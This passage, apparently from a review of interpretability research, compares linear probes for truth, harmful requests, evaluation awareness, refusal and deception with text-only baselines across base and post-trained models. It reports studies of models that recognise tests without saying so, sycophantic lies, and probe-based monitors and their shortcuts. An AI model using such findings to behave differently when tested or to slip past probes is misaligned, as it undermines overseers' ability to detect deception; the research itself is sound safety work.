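| The same, negated | 0.49 (0.38–0.62) |
| Companies | 0.53 (0.46–0.59) |
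| Common claims | 0.62 (0.59–0.65) |
| CounterFact, a set of true and altered facts | 0.53 (0.52–0.54) |
| One number being larger than another | 0.99 (0.97–1.00) |
| One number being smaller than another | 0.97 (0.96–0.99) |

On most datasets, the wording alone is nearly useless for predicting whether a statement is true, although it helps a little with translations and common claims. This fits the near-chance accuracy of truth probes on the randomized Llama, where the probes could also draw on the wording but not on any learned knowledge.

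The number comparisons are different because a few word pairs predict the answer. If a statement contains "than ninety", the second number is large, so a claim that the first number is larger is usually false. A classifier that adds up such clues can be almost perfectly accurate without representing truth. Probes trained and tested on these statements therefore show very little about whether a model represents truth.

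Transfer is a better test, because word clues from one dataset rarely help on another. Garg trained each text classifier on the same source data as the published probe and tested it on the same target:

| Trained on | Tested on | Wording alone | Probe, Llama-2-13B | Probe, Llama-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger and smaller numbers | Translations | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Cities, plain and negated | Negated translations | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
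| Cities | Negated cities | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.37 |
| Larger numbers | Smaller numbers | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.55 |

For the transfer from numbers to translations,

U = (0.97 − 0.49) / (1 − 0.49) = 0.48 / 0.51 = 0.94

The probe recovers 94% of what the wording left unexplained. Both Llama-2 models are base models, so alignment training can't be the reason.

The last two transfers look much worse. A text classifier trained on "larger" statements gets every "smaller" statement wrong, because statements containing "than ninety" tend to be false in the first set and true in the second. The 13B probe does almost as badly, so it probably learned which number was larger and not whether the statement was true. The negated city statements repeat the original pairs with "not" inserted and the labels flipped, so a text classifier that memorized the pairs scores 0.35. The probe on the 70B model scores 0.37, also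 worse than guessing.

Garg doesn't compute U when the floor is this far below chance. By the formula, the 70B probe would capture 55% of the headroom on "smaller" statements, although its accuracy of 0.55 is close to chance.

In the successful probes' training data, the wording clues largely cancel. "Than ninety" suggests a false statement in one number dataset and a true one in the other, and each city pair appears with both labels. Even so, n-gram baselines can't rule out that the probes picked up something that correlates with truth but takes knowledge to detect, such as how often people make a claim.

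### A user's age, gender and education

Probes for user attributes are at the other extreme. Chen and colleagues reported in 2024 that probes on Llama-2-Chat-13B could read a user's attributes from a conversation. Their reading probes used activations taken after a prompt asking the model about the user. Their control probes, intended for steering, used activations from the end of the user's message. Garg compared both with n-gram classifiers on the same conversations:

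| Attribute | Wording alone | Reading probe | Control probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Gender | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Education | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.95 |

Every reading probe scores within the margin of error of its text baseline, and every control probe scores below its baseline. U isn't useful here because the headroom is only 0.02 to 0.08. For example, U is 0.27 for the gender reading probe and −0.24 for the education reading probe, although both score within about 0.02 of their baselines.

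Baseline classifiers that see only the users' messages score 0.91 to 0.98, so the clues are in what the users write. These users are GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat playing roles. When Garg trained the text classifiers on GPT-3.5's conversations and tested them on Llama-2-Chat's, accuracy fell to 0.76–0.90, so part of the original signal was specific to how one model plays a role.

Llama-2-Chat may still represent its user despite these results. But the conversations were written to reveal the attribute, so the wording alone allows a high probe score. A model that infers a user's age from a remark about grandchildren would get the same score as one that only keeps track of the word "grandchildren".

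Garg's analysis of a model trained on Othello moves shows that a linear probe can fail to beat the floor even when the model has the information. A player's move flips some of the opponent's discs, so predicting the colour of each square requires working out the flips. A baseline that uses who placed each disc but ignores flips gets 80% of squares right, while a linear probe for black, white or empty gets only 74%. Relabelling the squares as "mine", "theirs" or "empty" from the point of view of the player to move raises the probe's accuracy to 99%, against a floor of 81%, because these labels match how the model stores the information.

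The result also depends on the baseline. A nonlinear probe for black, white or empty recovers 72% of the headroom over a baseline that uses only the square and the move number, but 45% over the one that also uses who placed each disc. Garg therefore recommends choosing the baseline before looking at the probe's score, or reporting several.

### Harmful requests

Harmful and harmless requests usually come from different datasets, which makes them easy to tell apart. *False Sense of Security* paired seven collections of malicious prompts with four collections of ordinary instructions and questions, and held out 20% of each combination for testing. Probes on the last token were more than 98% accurate. Naive Bayes classifiers, which only compare how often n-grams occur in each class, were 84–100% accurate and mostly above 95%. Even probes on first-layer activations were 94–98% accurate in a separate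 test, so the probes needed very little of the model's computation.

The probes reacted largely to phrasing. They still flagged most of the cleaned prompts, in which "How to make a bomb" might become "How to make a bread", as malicious. When the researchers also rephrased the cleaned prompts, accuracy recovered to 83–100%. The probes reacted to individual words as well, flagging 40–80% of harmless prompts that contained alarming vocabulary.

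Alignment training made little difference to these results. On malicious prompts from a dataset that the probes were not trained on, accuracy was 33–47% in three base models and 34–43% in their instruction-tuned versions.

Yet when the researchers asked the instruction-tuned models directly whether prompts were safe, the models classified 96.5–99.8% of the malicious ones correctly. The models could identify harmful prompts, but the probes had learned an easier way to separate the training data.

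The poor accuracy on new prompts may also make the problem look worse than it is. Each new test set contained either only malicious or only harmless prompts, so accuracy depends heavily on the probe's threshold. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, a threshold that caught 90% of unsafe prompts in one dataset caught only 19–34% of toxic prompts in another. A probe whose threshold fails on new data could still rank harmful prompts above harmless ones, and AUROC would measure how well it does so.

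That study also used prompts that are harder to classify by counting words. XSTest has 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts that share alarming words. For example, "How can I kill a Python process?" is safe and "How can I kill a person?" is unsafe. The study divided the prompts into eight groups, trained classifiers on seven and tested them on the eighth. The best text classifier, which used runs of three to five characters, reached an AUROC of 0.728. A classifier that used single words reached 0.679, and one that used prompt length reached 0.508.

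A second test used OR-Bench, which contrasts toxic prompts with harmless ones that sound dangerous. The text classifier, still trained on XSTest, scored 0.640. The table applies Garg's formula to these AUROCs, with a ceiling of 1:

| Base model | XSTest: probe | XSTest: U | OR-Bench: probe | OR-Bench: U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.55 | 0.747 | 0.30 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.66 | 0.669 | 0.08 |
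| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.63 | 0.702 | 0.17 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.75 | 0.840 | 0.56 |

On XSTest, the probes recover more than half the headroom in all four models. These are base models, so alignment training didn't put that information there. But on OR-Bench, the Llama probe does hardly better than the text alone, and only the largest model's probe recovers more than half the headroom.

Some of the probe's remaining advantage could come from vocabulary. A pretrained model gives related words similar vectors, so a probe trained on prompts about bombs may also react to "explosive", whereas an n-gram classifier can do so only if that word was in its training data. Conditional probing, an older method that Garg discusses, addresses this by using the model's word embeddings as the baseline and measuring what later layers add.

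Text baselines are strong for other safety probes too. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, TF-IDF classifiers had AUROCs of 0.90–0.98 for toxicity and jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's rules). They did worse on sentiment, where the meaning of a phrase such as "not bad" depends on how its words combine. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), TF-IDF classifiers used the text of the models' responses to detect sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. They scored 0.84–0.97, only 0.01–0.03 below the probes in a Gemma model and 0.03–0.08 below them in a Llama model.

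Better training data can remove some of these shortcuts. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) studied probes that look for hidden instructions in the emails and files an AI agent reads. Seven numbers describing position in the conversation and text length were enough for an AUROC of 0.91–0.98 on the standard test. The usual probes flagged a median of 80% of otherwise identical conversations without the attack. Adding such matched conversations and harmless lookalikes to the training data cut this to 17%.

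### Evaluation awareness

A model that detects it is being tested might behave better during the test than afterwards. Several groups have looked for a direction that represents being tested, but their data are weak because test prompts tend to look like exam questions, while real users write casually.

Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, studied Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Their preferred probe was the difference in means between "yes" and "no" answers to questions about whether the model was being tested. It separated test prompts from deployment prompts with an AUROC of 0.816. They compared it with three controls:

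- a random direction with matching statistics (0.517)
- the length of the prompt (0.584)
- the number of special characters (0.598)

Nguyen and colleagues concluded that the probe had found a meaningful feature and not a spurious correlation, but none of the controls measured vocabulary or layout. They noticed that prompts the probe classified as tests were often more structured, and that it mistook some users' maths questions for tests.

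In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) varied format and context separately across four groups of prompts, using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. She trained the standard probe only on benchmark questions and casual user messages, as in earlier work, and the paired probe on all four groups. The last two columns give the share of prompts that each probe classified as evaluation at layer 24.

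| Prompts | Context | Format | Standard probe | Paired probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions from the benchmarks MMLU, ARC and GSM8K | Evaluation | Benchmark | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Opening lines from MuTual, a dialogue-reasoning test | Evaluation | Casual | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Users' first messages from ShareGPT | Deployment | Casual | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ShareGPT messages rewritten as benchmark questions | Deployment | Benchmark | 94.5% | 7.2% |

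The standard probe classifies text by its format, regardless of context. Length can't explain this, because Devbunova matched the lengths of the two groups used to train the probe. Tone can't explain it either, because the probe classified almost none of the users' messages as evaluation when they were rewritten in academic prose without a benchmark layout. Some of the benchmark-style rewrites accidentally included answers, but removing those answers raised the error rate from 55–70% to about 94%. The result was nearly the same at every layer reported, from 8 to 31.

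After paired training, the error on rewritten messages fell to 7.2%. Devbunova takes this to mean that a probe can learn evaluation context once format no longer predicts it. But the paired probe could have learned to distinguish the sources instead. The evaluation prompts come from benchmarks and MuTual, the deployment prompts all come from ShareGPT, and the probe was tested on prompts from the same sources. The opening line of a MuTual dialogue contains little to indicate a test, so a score of 100% suggests that the probe detected MuTual's style. Devbunova calls these prompts a proxy and doesn't compare the paired probe with a text-only classifier. Testing the probe on new sources would be more convincing.

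*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) used Devbunova's controlled prompts to test whether models themselves could tell evaluation from deployment. The best of 32 models had an AUROC of 0.622. On ordinary transcripts, instruction tuning had raised the AUROC by 0.17 for Gemma-2-9B and 0.15 for Llama-3.1-8B, but on the controlled prompts the tuned versions scored 0.508 and 0.491, no better than guessing. Instruction tuning may therefore have made the models more sensitive to benchmark format rather than more aware of evaluation.

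Nayan and colleagues also found that, on a different set of evaluation and deployment prompts, probes kept an AUROC of at least 0.98 after paraphrasing, even though Gemma's own accuracy fell from 57.5% to 33.8%. They interpret this as a real representation that the model fails to express. But paraphrases keep the subject of a prompt, so a probe that relied on subject matter would still work.

All these studies label a prompt by its source, which may not match how the model classified it. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-27B to put the symbol § in its answer whenever it recognized an evaluation, without mentioning the evaluation in its reasoning. None of the ten linear probes they built on the original model, including several from earlier studies, reliably predicted the symbol.

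The symbol appeared mostly in answers to exam-like questions. When the system prompt identified the model as one that uses the symbol, the symbol appeared in 99.7% of answers to MMLU but only 5.0% of answers to HarmBench, a safety test of harmful requests. The HarmBench figure rose to 94.3% when the system prompt also stated that the conversation was an evaluation, so Donnelly and colleagues had taught the model to react to more than layout. Without that statement, though, format seems to be much of the evidence the model uses. Removing every format cue from the test data could therefore remove the model's awareness of being tested along with the artifact.

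## Truth and refusal directions in base and post-trained models

Researchers compare a base model with the assistant made from it to find out whether a direction comes from pretraining or post-training, which text-only baselines cannot show. The two models have nearly the same direction for the truth of simple statements. Published results on refusal seem to contradict each other, but much of the disagreement goes away if recognizing a harmful request and declining it are separate properties. The remaining disagreement is hard to settle because the pretraining data of recent base models already includes a lot of chatbot conversation.

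### Forward and backward transfer

Suppose a researcher computes a direction v_B from the base model and a direction v_P from its post-trained version. The simplest way to compare them is to compute their cosine. A more informative test is to use each direction in the other model, as a probe or for steering, and check whether it works as well as that model's own direction. Forward transfer means using v_B in the post-trained model, and backward transfer means using v_P in the base model.

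Swapping makes sense only because post-training starts from the base model's weights, so each entry of an activation keeps roughly the same role. The entries would be unrelated in two models trained separately. Laubrock checked this by feeding the output of the lower layers of one version of a model directly into the upper layers of another version, with no conversion. In both model families tested, every hybrid handled ordinary text fluently.

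A low cosine does not rule out successful transfer. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, trained truth probes on different kinds of statement and asked how well the cosine of two probes predicts the AUROC of one on the other's data. The ordinary cosine explained 56% of the variation. A weighted version explained 98%:

cos_Σ(u, v) = uᵀΣv / √(uᵀΣu · vᵀΣv)

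Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations, which records how much they vary along each axis and how their values on different axes vary together. The term uᵀΣv is the covariance of the scores u·h and v·h, so the weighted cosine is the correlation between two probes' scores on the same texts.

For example, suppose the activations have a variance of 100 along one axis and 1 along the other, with no correlation between the axes. The probes (1, 3) and (1, −3) have an ordinary cosine of −0.8, but their scores have a correlation of 0.83 because the activations vary little along the axis where the probes differ. When the cosine and a transfer test conflict, the transfer test therefore deserves more weight.

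### Truth

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, compared three versions of Llama-3.1-8B: the base model, Meta's Instruct version, and a model other developers made from the same base using only supervised fine-tuning. In each model, they computed a truth direction as the difference between the mean activations for true and false statements at layer 12. They used six datasets, computing the direction on five and testing it on the sixth.

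| Test statements | Base direction in the base model | Instruct direction in the Instruct model | Base direction in the Instruct model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities and their countries | 81.1% | 94.7% | 95.9% |
| Spanish–English translations | 97.2% | 95.2% | 98.9% |
| Home countries of inventors | 92.7% | 88.7% | 92.2% |
| Classes of animals | 97.2% | 98.8% | 96.5% |
| Chemical symbols | 92.0% | 96.2% | 95.1% |
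| Scientific facts | 77.1% | 82.5% | 80.9% |

The base model's direction classified 93.2% of statements correctly on average when applied to the Instruct model, compared with 92.7% for the Instruct model's own direction. Applying the base model's direction worked equally well in the model trained only with supervised fine-tuning, as did applying base Mistral-7B's direction to its Instruct version. The cosine similarities between the three Llama directions were also high.

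Steering gave the same answer. Du and colleagues asked the models whether a statement was TRUE or FALSE and measured D, the probability of TRUE minus the probability of FALSE. For false statements, they defined the effect of steering as

effect = (D after steering − D before) / (1 − D before)

An effect of 0 means no change, and 1 means that the model answered TRUE to the false statement with certainty. A matching formula covers true statements. In the Instruct model, the effects were 0.62 to 0.88 with its own direction and 0.66 to 0.90 with the base model's direction. The two differed by at most 0.04 on any one dataset. Without steering, the Instruct model answered FALSE with certainty to "The city of Paris is in China". With either direction, it answered TRUE with a probability of 94%.

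For these statements, the truth direction already exists in the base model and carries over to the post-trained model. The truth directions that Marks and Tegmark reported in 2023 also came from base models.

In another experiment, Du and colleagues found that post-trained models could still use the base model's representations of facts but had also developed new ones that the base model could not use. They copied single activations from a run on a true statement into a run on a false one. Activations from the base model almost always had the expected effect in the post-trained model, but activations from the post-trained model often failed in the base model.

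The close match may also depend on the type of statement. All six datasets contain plain affirmative statements, and post-training seems to change the direction for negated ones. Laubrock trained a truth probe on statements such as "The city of Bokaro is in India" and applied it to negated statements in the same model. The figures below are Laubrock's sensitivity scores converted to AUROC.

| Model | Base | After supervised fine-tuning |
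|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.18 | 0.69 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 0.16 | 0.98 |

In the base models, the probe ranked most negated statements in the wrong order. It had learned whether the city and country matched, and it ignored the word "not". The base Llama-2 probes in Garg's comparison also did badly on negated city statements. A probe trained on negated statements was perfect in both base models, so these models already combined the fact with the negation. Fine-tuning changed whether a direction learned from plain statements captured that combination.

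The measured effect of post-training also depends on where in the prompt researchers probe the model. Du and colleagues read the truth direction at the end of the statement. Laubrock swapped probes between base and post-trained models. Probes for whether a person or an AI had written a text lost little accuracy at the tokens of that text, but at the last token of the prompt, where the model forms its answer, the loss grew with layer depth. Truth probes at that last token also lost accuracy in the upper layers, except for negated statements in OLMo 2. The end of a statement may therefore be where post-training changes the model least.

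Ying and colleagues found that post-training moves a model's representation of sycophantic lies away from those of other falsehoods. In these lies, a model gives up its own answer to agree with a user who claims expertise. Probes trained on ordinary true and false statements had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base versions of Llama 8B and 70B, but 0.59 and 0.62 in the chat versions. The probes therefore miss more of these lies in the chat models, though they are weak in the base models too. Training a probe on all kinds of statement together fixed the problem in the 70B chat model, so that model still had a truth direction shared across them.

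Finally, the prompt can change a truth direction without any training. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), adding an instruction to judge whether a statement is correct made the truth directions for simple facts nearly perpendicular to those found without it, in early and middle layers. Different wordings gave similar directions, so the presence of an instruction mattered more than its wording. If a researcher gives the base model a bare statement and the assistant a full chat prompt, a low cosine similarity between their directions may reflect the different prompts rather than post-training. Du and colleagues avoided this problem for truth by using the same bare statements in every model, but they used different prompt formats for refusal.

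### Four findings on refusal

Arditi and colleagues found their refusal direction in chat models, then looked for it in four of the corresponding base models. They ran both versions of each model on harmful and harmless requests and computed the cosine similarity between the last token's activation and the chat model's refusal direction. In both versions, the similarity was high for harmful requests and low for harmless ones. They took this to mean that the direction already exists in the base model and that safety training repurposes it for refusal.

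This is evidence of backward transfer only in the sense that the chat model's direction separates harmful from harmless requests in the base model. It does not show that the base model uses that direction to refuse. The harmful and harmless requests also came from different collections, so some of the separation may reflect differences in vocabulary.

Base models refuse some harmful requests, although Arditi and colleagues assumed that they do not refuse at all. Later in 2024, other interpretability researchers gave 100 harmful requests to the base and chat versions of Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B. They counted an answer as a refusal if it opened with a phrase such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry". The base models refused 48% of the requests on average, and the chat models refused 90%. Steering the base models with the chat models' refusal directions made them refuse more often, even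 when the requests were harmless.

Forward transfer was much weaker in Du and colleagues' experiments. They added refusal directions to post-trained models answering 100 harmless requests and counted how many answers opened with a refusal.

| Model | No steering | With its own direction | With the base model's direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | 100% | 8% |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 2% | 75% | 9% |
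| Qwen-1.5-0.5B-Chat | 3% | 68% | 27% |
| Llama-3.1-8B with supervised fine-tuning only | 1% | 100% | 85% |

In the Llama models, the base direction also had very low cosine similarity with both post-trained directions. Du and colleagues conclude that post-training changes the refusal direction and that the base direction transfers to post-trained models only to a limited extent.

The last row of the table doesn't fit this conclusion. The base direction made the fine-tuned Llama refuse 85% of harmless requests, but made the base model refuse only 59%. Du and colleagues suggest that supervised fine-tuning left this model especially prone to refuse and that later preference optimization reduced the tendency in the Instruct version. But different developers trained these two models on different data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of preference optimization. Qwen is also a partial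 exception. The base direction lowered Qwen's refusal of harmful requests almost as much as Qwen's own direction did, while it had little effect in the Llama and Gemma Instruct models.

Some of the low cosine similarity in Llama may also come from the method. Du and colleagues tried every layer and several token positions in each model and kept the direction that worked best. For Llama, all three directions came from layer 11, but from different tokens: the fourth from the end of the prompt in the base model, the second from the end in the fine-tuned model, and the last in the Instruct model. The prompt formats also differed. Directions taken from different tokens and prompt formats could have a low cosine similarity even within a single model.

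For Gemma and Qwen, both directions came from the last token and the same layer, which makes the comparison fairer. Forward transfer was still weak in Gemma, so token position alone cannot explain the weak transfer.

Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, asked which smaller features make up the refusal direction. They trained sparse autoencoders on six base models. Each autoencoder has a dictionary of 65,536 entries, 100 of which are active at a time. The autoencoders still worked when applied to the chat versions of these models. Switching from web text to chat conversations raised the unexplained variance by about 5%, and switching from the base model to the chat model added another 2–3%.

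Galichin and colleagues compared which entries were active in the base and chat models, using tokens for which the two models' activations had a cosine below 0.9. The number of entries active in both models, divided by the number active in either, was between 0.1 and 0.5. If each model had 100 active entries, the two would share between 18 and 67. The researchers call this change feature drift, meaning that fine-tuning mostly keeps the existing features but changes the contexts in which they are active.

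They then applied the idea to refusal in Gemma-2-2B. They ranked the dictionary entries by how much more active each was on harmful requests than on harmless ones, once using the base model and once using the chat model. From the top 64 entries of each ranking, they built the closest match they could to the chat model's refusal direction.

| | Entries chosen in the chat model | Entries chosen in the base model |
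|---|---|---|
| Cosine with the refusal direction | 0.51 | 0.34 |
| Share of its squared length captured | 26% | 12% |
| Harmless requests refused after steering | about 50% | under 5% |

Only five entries were in both groups. The second row of the table is the square of the first, and by that measure even the chat-selected entries leave about three quarters of the direction unexplained. Both matches are still much better than chance. Gemma-2-2B's residual stream has 2,304 dimensions, so each random direction captures 1/2304 of the squared length on average. About half of 64 random directions would point the wrong way and be unusable, because the method allows no negative weights, so a random choice would capture about 32/2304, or 1.4%.

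"Feature drift" describes these results well, but "repurposed" slightly overstates them. The chat-selected entries exist in the base model's dictionary, so fine-tuning did not have to create them. But a dictionary with many more entries than dimensions can partly reconstruct many directions, including new ones, and 74% of the refusal direction remains outside the match. Galichin and colleagues also describe refusal as absent from base models, which is hard to reconcile with the 48% average, which includes a larger Gemma 2 base model.

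### A direction with two components

All four findings can be true at once if the chat model's refusal direction combines two things. Let u be a direction of length 1 that separates harmful requests from harmless ones. Let v be another direction of length 1, at right angles to u, that separates requests the model is about to refuse from those it is about to answer. Suppose that a harmful request shifts the base model's activation by u and the chat model's activation by u + 3v. The differences in means are then

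r_base = u

r_chat = u + 3v

and their cosine is 1/√(1 + 9), or 0.32.

r_chat can still detect harmful requests in the base model despite a low cosine like this. The base model's activations on harmful requests average 0.32 higher along r_chat than its activations on harmless ones. If the activations in each group have a standard deviation of 0.1 along this direction, the group means are more than three standard deviations apart and the AUROC is about 0.99. Arditi and colleagues would see this separation.

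Steering gives a different result. If refusal depends mainly on v, adding r_base to the chat model has little effect because r_base contains no v. This is the weak forward transfer that Du and colleagues found. Backward transfer, which adds r_chat to the base model, can still produce refusals because r_chat contains v, provided the base model's later layers respond to v.

The same reasoning applies to Galichin and colleagues' result. Features that respond to harmful requests in the base model would mostly represent u, so they could match part of the refusal direction but would not cause refusals. On this account, pretraining teaches the model to recognize harmful requests, and post-training links this recognition to refusal. But the example is invented, and a real model might not have two such components.

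### Harmfulness and refusal

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found evidence for both components in post-trained models. In a chat prompt, a few fixed tokens follow the user's request and mark where the assistant should begin. The team compared activations at the end of the request with those at the end of these fixed tokens. Because harmful requests usually lead to refusals, the team also examined harmful requests that the model accepted and harmless requests that it refused.

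Activations grouped by whether the request was harmful at the end of the request, and by whether the model was about to refuse at the end of the prompt. When the model accepted a harmful request, the activations were therefore close to those for other harmful requests at the end of the request, but close to those for accepted harmless requests at the end of the prompt.

Steering along either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction made the models refuse harmless requests, so that test did not distinguish between them. Zhao and colleagues then added a question to each request, asking whether the request could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" or "No". Steering harmless requests along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

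The change to "Certainly" is good evidence that the harmfulness direction affects the model's judgement of the request and does not just make it decline. The unchanged "No" is weaker evidence because "No" is also a natural way to refuse, so a direction that promotes refusal words would produce it whether or not the model's judgement changed. In reply to a reader's question, Zhao and colleagues agreed that the refusal direction may just produce refusal words directly. *HARC* (2026) also treats harmfulness and refusal as separable directions in aligned models and uses fine-tuning to tie them together.

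The difference between positions also affects comparisons with base models. Galichin and colleagues chose their base-model features at a line break right after the request, but their chat-model features at the end of the chat format. If harmfulness is clearest at the end of the request and refusal is clearest at the end of the prompt, features chosen at these two positions would differ even within one chat model. Position, rather than training, could therefore partly explain why the overlap is only 5 in 64.

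Like Arditi and colleagues' result, the XSTest comparison described earlier supports the idea that post-trained models inherit harm recognition from their base models. Probes on base models beat the best text classifier, though by less on a second dataset, and alignment training cannot explain that advantage.

Zhao and colleagues also report that a model's internal judgement of harmfulness survived further training that taught it to accept harmful instructions. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) found that harmful fine-tuning rotated harmfulness-related directions by 54.4° on average (a cosine of 0.58). Over the same training, the probability that a model's answer opened with a refusal fell from 0.52–0.92 to 0.03–0.07. The two papers' results are compatible because a model can keep information about harm while representing it along a partly different direction.

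The link between harm and refusal may not come only from post-training. In Du and colleagues' tests, base Llama-3.1-8B refused 21% of harmful requests but only 1% of harmless ones. Without such a link, it would have refused both equally often.

*Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) found a stronger link in the base version of Olmo 3 7B by fixing the first words of its answers to XSTest prompts. Starting with "I'm sorry" made the model refuse both safe and unsafe requests, as we would expect from a network that continues text. But starting with a blank line and "Okay" made its refusals more selective, closer to those of the post-trained versions. With that opening, it gave harmful answers to 0.2% of unsafe requests, compared with 42.4% without the blank line.

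Such a small change in the opening could not teach the model which requests are harmful or that an assistant should decline them, so the base model must already have learned both. The opening affected whether it acted on that knowledge. Post-training therefore seems to strengthen an existing link between recognizing harmful requests and declining them, and to make it reliable across prompts, at least in this model. For Olmo 3, however, the link may not have come from ordinary web text, because its midtraining data included instructions.

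Zhao and colleagues studied only post-trained models, so they do not show that harmfulness and refusal are separate in base models. A direct test would compute both directions in a base model and in the assistant trained from it, using the same two token positions and the same prompt format, and then try each model's directions in the other. If models learn to recognize harm in pretraining and learn most of the link between harm and refusal in post-training, the base model's harmfulness direction should work in the assistant, but its refusal direction should not.

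### What recent base models have already read

Comparing a base model with its assistant version isolates the effect of post-training only if the pretraining data contains nothing similar to the post-training data. This has been hard to guarantee since ChatGPT was released in late 2022. People post chatbot conversations online, including refusals, and developers collect them along with other web pages. Many developers also deliberately add instructions and answers to the pretraining data. The developers of Qwen2 did this, and also used earlier Qwen models to write some of the pretraining data.

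Filtering pretraining data can have a similar effect without adding any refusals. Gemma 2's developers filtered its data to reduce unsafe text. If a filter removes most passages in which someone asks for something harmful and gets it, a model trained on the rest would be more likely to refuse a harmful request, even without refusal training.

Galichin and colleagues found possible evidence of this in Qwen2.5. Dictionaries trained on its base models worked almost as well on the chat versions, with a smaller drop than in Gemma or Llama. They attribute this to the large amount of conversation in Qwen's pretraining data. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), contamination of the Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3 base models also confounded many early studies of reinforcement learning. The three recent base models in *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* (2026) refused between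 29.5% and 97.5% of direct harmful requests, and Qwen refused the most.

Some researchers now deliberately teach refusal during pretraining. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) describes rewriting web pages with a high harm rating as dialogues in which an assistant declines a request and explains why. In *Beyond Safe Data* (2026), pretraining on text with added safety reflections cut the success rate of attacks on the base model, before any fine-tuning, from 9.89% to 2.92%, and a variant cut it to 1.01%. Part of the alignment training of such models happens during pretraining, so finding a refusal direction in the base model would not show whether ordinary text is enough to create one.

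Older models avoid most of these problems. LLaMA 1 7B, one of the three models in the 2024 refusal experiment, was trained on data from before ChatGPT, and its base version still refused about half of the harmful requests. Its refusals were short and blunt, whereas Vicuna, the chat model built on it, gave long moral explanations. Steering the base model with its own refusal direction often made it claim that it did not understand the request or could not help. Interventions on the refusal direction also affected the two models differently, so fine-tuning may have changed the refusal mechanism more in LLaMA 1 than in Gemma 2 or Qwen 1.5.

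One explanation is that newer base models learned refusal from chatbot transcripts and LLaMA 1 did not. Another is that LLaMA 1 was less capable. It sometimes just repeated the instruction, and a model that struggles to follow a request may have no consistent way of declining one.

One of the researchers later tested Pythia 12B, an open model whose training text predates ChatGPT. With a plain user-and-assistant format, the model refused 13% of harmful requests and often wrote nonsense. When the prompt first described a conversation with a helpful and polite AI assistant, the model refused all of them. Many of these refusals were again claims of inability. The 100% figure also needs a comparison with harmless requests, because a model that refused everything would get the same score.

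These tests counted refusals by their opening words, which makes the results from older models hard to interpret. Sentences such as "Sorry, I can't help with that" are common in online discussions, where they often mean that the writer does not know the answer. The tests would count a base model that repeats such sentences as refusing, even if it had not recognized any harm. The results from older models therefore show that a model can give refusal-like answers without training on chatbot transcripts, but they do not show that pretraining alone produces the kind of refusal an assistant gives.

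Researchers could distinguish between these possibilities using models trained on much older text. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes pretraining on historical text, which contains crimes, warnings and refused favours but no conversations with AI assistants. Researchers could look for harmfulness and refusal directions in such a model, fine-tune it to refuse harmful requests, and look again. Nobody appears to have published a refusal test on such a model.

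## Deception and misaligned-persona directions before fine-tuning

A base model has no fixed role as an assistant, so it is hard to say when it is lying. Work on deception directions therefore mostly uses chat models, some of which researchers have fine-tuned further to make them lie or misbehave. Comparing such a model with the version from before the extra fine-tuning shows whether that fine-tuning created a direction. If the direction already existed, the comparison usually can't show whether it came from pretraining or alignment training, because the earlier version has had both.

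### Giving the original model the same transcript

Suppose a researcher fine-tunes a chat model to lie about one topic, and a probe separates its lies from its honest answers. The probe may be detecting the model's internal state when it lies, or it may be detecting something in the conversation that any capable reader would notice, such as an odd question. To find out, the researcher can feed the finished transcripts to the original model, which neither wrote the lies nor was trained to tell them, and run the same test on its activations.

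For a transcript t, the fine-tuned model's activation is the original model's activation plus whatever the fine-tuning changed:

h_tuned(t) = h_original(t) + δ(t)

A probe w then gives the score

w·h_tuned(t) = w·h_original(t) + w·δ(t)

If the first term alone separates lies from honest answers as well as the sum does, a high AUROC in the fine-tuned model is not evidence about δ, the part that fine-tuning added.

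The original model is a stronger control than an n-gram classifier because it can use everything it has learned about the text's meaning. This control is also easy to run when the fine-tuning uses LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra matrices called an adapter. Removing the adapter restores the original model.

A high score in the original model means that these transcripts can't be used to show whether the fine-tuned model has an internal state of lying. The control also works only if the lies depend on the fine-tuning. If a chat model lies because it was prompted to, there is no adapter to remove, and the nearest equivalent is to run the base model on the transcript.

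### Lies that share their wording

*The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) used this control along with several others. It mainly studied Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and took its test data from Liars' Bench, a collection of lies and honest answers that the tested models wrote.

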